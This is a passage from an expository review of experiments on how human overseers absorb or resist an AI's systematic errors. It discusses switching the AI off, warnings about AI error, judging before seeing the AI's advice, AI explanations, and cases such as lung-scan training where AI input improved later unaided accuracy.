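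Another option is to compare each patient before and after treatment, as in the headache diaries that Blanco and colleagues used. This works better for long-lasting conditions than for illnesses that people recover from on their own. People also tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would have improved without it.

When there isn't enough of a drug for everyone, some patients will go without it whatever the hospital does. If the hospital used a lottery within each label to decide who gets the drug, it could compare treated and untreated patients who have the same label. Giving the drug to the "highly sensitive" patients first would reproduce the problem, because the label would again determine who is treated. If the shortage is temporary, the lottery could decide who waits, and the hospital could compare the two groups before the second one starts treatment.

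Late outcomes are harder to learn from, and the research on AI labels offers almost no guidance about them. The physicians saw every result immediately. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning, but their reanalysis did not measure how much. A clinic that sees ten patients a week and waits twelve weeks for results would make about 120 decisions before getting its first complete outcome. By then the overseer might have forgotten the patient and would have had time to get used to following the label.

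A count display would solve the memory problem if it stored each label and decision until the outcome arrived. It would also have to avoid counting patients too early. Suppose most recoveries happen within four weeks, but the clinic records a failure only after twelve. A table that adds each result as it comes in would at first show only recoveries, among treated and untreated patients alike, so a good drug would look the same as a useless one. The clinic can prevent this by adding patients only when everyone who started in the same week has reached twelve weeks.

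## Do warnings, explanations or working without the label help?

An organisation that can't change which outcomes its overseers see could instead remove the label, show it later, attach a warning to it or explain it. Researchers have tried versions of all four, but they mostly measured how accurate people were or how often they followed bad advice. None of the experiments below gave people outcomes that could have exposed a wrong label.

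### Taking the label away

The simplest remedy is to switch the AI off. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people then stop making the AI's errors. It used the tissue images that the medical students later diagnosed by the more common cell colour. Above each image, a simulated AI recommended "positive" or "negative". The AI was always right except on images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, where it was always wrong.

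In one experiment, 100 people classified 60 images with the AI and then 25 without it, while 99 others worked alone throughout. In another, 197 people classified 40 images with the AI and 40 without it, and about half of them used the AI first. The table gives error rates for the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

| Group | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI for 60 images, then alone for 25 | 35% | 18% |
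| Alone for all 85 images | 6% | 5% |
| AI for 40 images, then alone for 40 | 37% | 33% |
| Alone for 40 images, then AI for 40 | 7% | 37% |

Switching the AI off halved the errors in the first experiment, but they were still more than three times as common as among people who had never used it. In the second experiment, the drop was not statistically significant.

Losing an AI's help can hurt performance even when the help was good. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading task with 168 people. After losing the AI, those who had used it solved 76% of the final problems, while those who had always worked alone solved 89%. The former AI users also skipped more problems. But a general loss of effort can't explain the errors in the tissue task. Images with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones reverse the proportions in the problem cases, and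 the AI had classified them correctly. Without the AI, the same people misclassified only 1% to 2% of these images.

More specifically, they seem to have picked up the AI's threshold for calling an image positive. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that the AI's error can be described as a shifted threshold. Suppose that mostly dark cells mean disease, so the correct threshold is 50%. An AI that calls an image positive at 40% dark but negative at 30% behaves as if the threshold were between 30% and 40%. Anyone who adopted that threshold would repeat the AI's errors and would also call an evenly mixed image positive. Vicente and Matute included five evenly mixed images in the unassisted phase, and people who had already worked with the AI tended to classify them in the direction of the AI's error. In the first experiment, they did so on an average of 2.9 of the five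 images, compared with 2.2 for people who had never used the AI.

Individual participants differed widely from these averages. With the AI on in the first experiment, the standard deviation of the error rate across participants was 39 percentage points, compared with about 15 if everyone had been equally likely to follow a wrong recommendation. Many participants probably ignored the bad advice almost every time, while others nearly always took it.

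The main task gave no feedback on whether answers were right, so these experiments tested whether people keep making an AI's error after its advice stops, not whether they recover when outcomes contradict it. Participants could have corrected themselves by looking closely, because they knew the rule and could see the cells. Physicians in the drug task could not check their answers this way. With feedback, though, participants in the tissue task might have corrected their errors within a few rounds.

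More time with an AI doesn't necessarily help either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people over four weeks of AI-supported sessions. From one session to the next, their accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points on new items they judged just after losing the AI's support, compared with 3.5 points on items they judged before getting it. The researchers attributed the difference at least partly to fatigue or short-term dependence. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves in several kinds of judgement.

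### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

If people are going to keep using the AI, a warning is the easiest precaution. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested two kinds of warning with the same tissue images. In each of three experiments, people with access to the AI classified 60 images with it and then 25 without it.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 17%. In the second experiment, with 198 people, half read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI. The table again gives error rates for the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

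| Experiment | What people read | Errors in the first 60 images | Errors in the last 25, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

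Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that it is better to stress an AI's errors than its accuracy. I think the evidence for that is weak. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, in the second half of the AI phase. The two wordings did not differ significantly (p = 0.997), and there were no significant differences between groups once the AI was off.

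The general warning had a clearer, though modest, effect in the second experiment (p = 0.005). Its partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation between people that the warning accounts for, was 0.039, compared with 0.043 in the first experiment. The figure was much larger in the third experiment (0.145), but mainly because people with the AI made many more errors than people without it. Among people with the AI, the warning barely changed how often they followed the AI's bad advice.

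Judging by the averages, once the AI was off, the unwarned group made 18 percentage points more errors than people who had never had it, and the warning removed about half of that excess. Vicente and Matute take it as evidence that the warning protected people that only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the group that had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other. The warned group's comparison with people who had never had the AI gave p = 0.485 after a strict correction for multiple tests, and would give about 0.04 without it. So warned people probably kept some of the AI's error.

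Warnings seem to help but don't solve the problem, and the evidence is firmer when the experiments are combined. If "20% wrong" counts as the warning in the first experiment, the published averages and standard deviations imply that warnings reduced later unassisted errors by about 12 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 6 to 17).

One reason may be that people already know the AI makes mistakes, and knowing how often it is wrong doesn't help them identify which cases to check. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true rate than the other two groups' estimates, but they made the most errors. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned people who had used the AI said they had noticed errors.

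The wording about the error rate didn't noticeably harm performance on images where the AI was right, but people could classify those images without help, so this was an easy test. On a harder task, a warning could lead people to reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Aimen Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

Participants received feedback only in the practice trials, before the AI appeared. The experiments therefore show that warnings can reduce reliance on an AI and later repetition of its errors, but not whether warnings help people learn from outcomes. Warnings might help with that too. In the earlier example of a label that implied a 40% recovery rate, a warning that lowered a physician's starting confidence from 95% to 80% would have lowered the justified final confidence from 47% to 16%. But the warning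 would do little for a physician who keeps discounting outcomes that contradict the label.

### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

In many workplaces the AI's assessment comes first, and a person confirms or changes it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested having the person judge first. They asked 150 people to read witness testimony and rate the probability that a defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. Each person judged three cases, and in the last one a simulated AI's assessment contradicted the testimony.

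Of the people who gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's wrong assessment, 66% agreed with the testimony, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first. But the people who had judged on their own then saw the assessment too and could confirm or modify it. At that step, only 43% of them gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group.

Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 adopted the AI's wrong answer after seeing it. Another 32 gave the right answer, and the remaining 32 settled on "medium". The wrong advice apparently made people unsure of a judgement they had been able to make on their own.

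A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave much the same result. People who judged first gave more accurate ratings of guilt, but after seeing the AI's assessments, 31% of them were right on all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of the others. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI as a second opinion, with another person or a committee reviewing any disagreement. That would at least keep a record of the person's first judgement.

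Even judgements people make before seeing an AI's advice may not stay independent for long. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) had people estimate the chances of influenza and dengue before and after receiving an AI's advice. When the AI was biased, even the dengue estimates they made before seeing each new piece of advice rose from case to case. Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments also suggest that practice alone doesn't protect people from an AI's influence. People who first classified 40 images on their own made errors on 7% of the critical kind. Once they had the AI's help, they made errors on 37%, the same rate as people who had used it from the start.

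The guilt experiments tested accuracy and compliance, but participants were never told the right verdict, so the results can't show whether deciding first helps anyone find out that an AI is wrong.

In the drug task, the order could matter for a different reason. A physician who had to make a final treatment decision before seeing the label couldn't treat the two groups differently because of it. Showing the label with the outcome would still let the physician learn whether it predicted anything. If physicians treated 73% of the patients with each label, their overall rate for the working drug, they would no longer create a gap in recovery by treating one group more often. The standard error for the difference in the drug's effect between the labels would also fall from 29 points to 24. Letting physicians revise their decision after seeing the label would undo most of these improvements.

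None of the experiments on order tried such a design. Its drawback is that if the labels were right, ignoring them would mean giving the drug to some patients who would gain little and withholding it from some who would gain a lot. A clinic might therefore hide the label for a random fraction of patients and use it normally for the rest.

### Explaining the answer

Another common proposal is for the AI to give its reasons. An older experiment with simulated AI advice suggests that people learn from these reasons only if they have to use them. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions. The first measured what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third measured what they had learned.

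The measure of learning was the share of possible improvement a person achieved, so someone who went from 50% correct to 75% correct would score 0.5. The table compares three kinds of AI help with two kinds of ordinary feedback that the same people received on other questions.

| AI help | Learning with AI help | Learning when told only "correct" or "not quite" | Learning when also given an explanation after answering |
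|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended answer with an explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, but after people had given their own answer | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only, with no recommended answer | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help led to better answers at the time. But people learned from the AI only when it gave an explanation without a recommendation, such as telling them that avocados contain a lot of fat and leaving them to work out which meal to choose. When the AI also recommended an answer, they could skip the reasoning, even if they had first decided for themselves. Gajos and Mamykina got the same result when they repeated the experiment on explanations alone with new participants. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

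The AI in these experiments was always right, so they measured learning from correct advice. Explanations might also help someone catch bad advice if the stated reason is visibly false, but a plausible reason for a wrong label could just as easily make the label more convincing. People learned about as much from an explanation given after their own answer had been marked as from an explanation alone. This fits Berger and colleagues' pooled result that explanations helped only where people also saw outcomes.

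Some explanations may create new false beliefs. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the AI's output, such as "if Tom had owned an office plant, the AI would have predicted a higher salary". This can be true of the AI even though buying a plant won't get anyone a raise. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested whether people confuse what would change the AI's prediction with what would change a person's salary. They asked 93 people about nine factors, including education, expensive haircuts and office plants. People rated how well each factor predicted salary and whether they would recommend it to a friend who wanted to earn more.

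People who saw the counterfactual explanations recommended the factors more strongly than people who saw only the AI's prediction. They didn't consider the factors better predictors, so the explanations specifically affected their beliefs about causes. The effect was fairly small, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people. In that experiment, a note that AI systems learn correlations rather than causes brought the recommendations down to the level of people who had seen no explanation.

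Suppose an AI tells the physician overseeing it that it would have labelled a patient "highly sensitive" if a blood marker had been higher. The physician might conclude that the marker makes the drug work, when the AI has only described its own rule. Tešić and Hahn's note might prevent that conclusion, but they didn't show participants any salary data, so they tested how a false causal belief forms, not whether evidence can correct it.

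### When AI input teaches people something true

AI advice can also teach people. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, ran two field experiments at a large teaching hospital in China. Medical students with no training in radiology learned to judge from chest scans whether a lung nodule was cancerous. A commercial AI system outlined the nodule and gave a probability of cancer, usually with measurements such as the nodule's size and density.

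In the first experiment, 336 students attended a short workshop on ten real cases, with or without the AI's input, and then judged 30 scans, again with or without it. Among students who judged the scans unaided, those whose workshop had included the AI got slightly more right (71% versus 68%). They raised fewer false alarms but also seemed to miss slightly more cancers, although the difference in missed cancers fell just short of statistical significance.

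The second experiment, with 240 students, gave stronger results. One group had the AI for the first 15 scans and then lost it. On the last 15 scans, these students got 88% right, compared with 78% for students who had never had the AI. A third group had seen only the outlined nodules and probabilities during the workshop and got 82% right.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found some benefit after AI access ended. People who had used an AI assistant for a task did somewhat better on follow-up questions about it, and neither the more educated nor the less educated participants showed signs of harm. The questions came immediately afterwards, so they don't show that anyone gained a lasting skill.

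The results for the lung scans differ sharply from those for the tissue images. The table compares the strongest lung scan result with Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiment that used 60 assisted images.

| | Tissue images | Lung scans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Pattern of the AI's errors | Every image of one kind | Not reported |
| Accuracy of people who never had the AI, in the final phase | 95% on the kind of image the AI got wrong | 78% on all scans |
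| Right answers shown during AI-assisted cases | No | None mentioned |
| Later unaided accuracy of people who had used the AI | 13 points lower on that kind of image | 10 points higher on all scans |

The AI's overall accuracy can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both. People's ability to do the task without help mattered more. Participants in the tissue task already knew the rule and could see the cells, so all they could learn from the AI was its mistake. The medical students were beginners, and the AI's judgments were usually better than theirs.

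The pattern of errors probably matters too. Someone who learns an AI's general habits will mostly learn the right thing if its mistakes are scattered, but will also learn the mistake if the AI always makes the same one. The wrong labels in the drug task are an extreme case, because the only thing people could learn from them was a difference between the groups that didn't exist.

Being told the right answers doesn't seem to explain the difference either. He and colleagues do not say whether the workshops revealed the confirmed diagnoses. But the students who gained most had an ordinary workshop without AI and then practised with it, and the paper doesn't mention anyone telling them which scans they had got right. They may have treated the AI's probabilities as an answer key. That works well when the AI is accurate, but a person who treats a wrong label this way has no way to discover the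 error. He and colleagues also suggest, though their experiments didn't test this, that the students learned because they had to combine the AI's input with what they saw in the scan. That would fit Gajos and Mamykina's result.

A single accuracy figure can hide both what people learned from an AI's correct answers and what they learned from its errors. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* makes this point about the experiment in which 86 medical students classified tissue images. It separates later performance on the kinds of image the AI had classified correctly from later repetition of the AI's systematic error, because the same AI can have a good effect on one and a bad effect on the other. He and colleagues report that students who had the AI during the first experiment's test rejected its wrong predictions about two thirds of the time. They do not report whether students who had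 lost the AI went on to repeat its particular mistakes.
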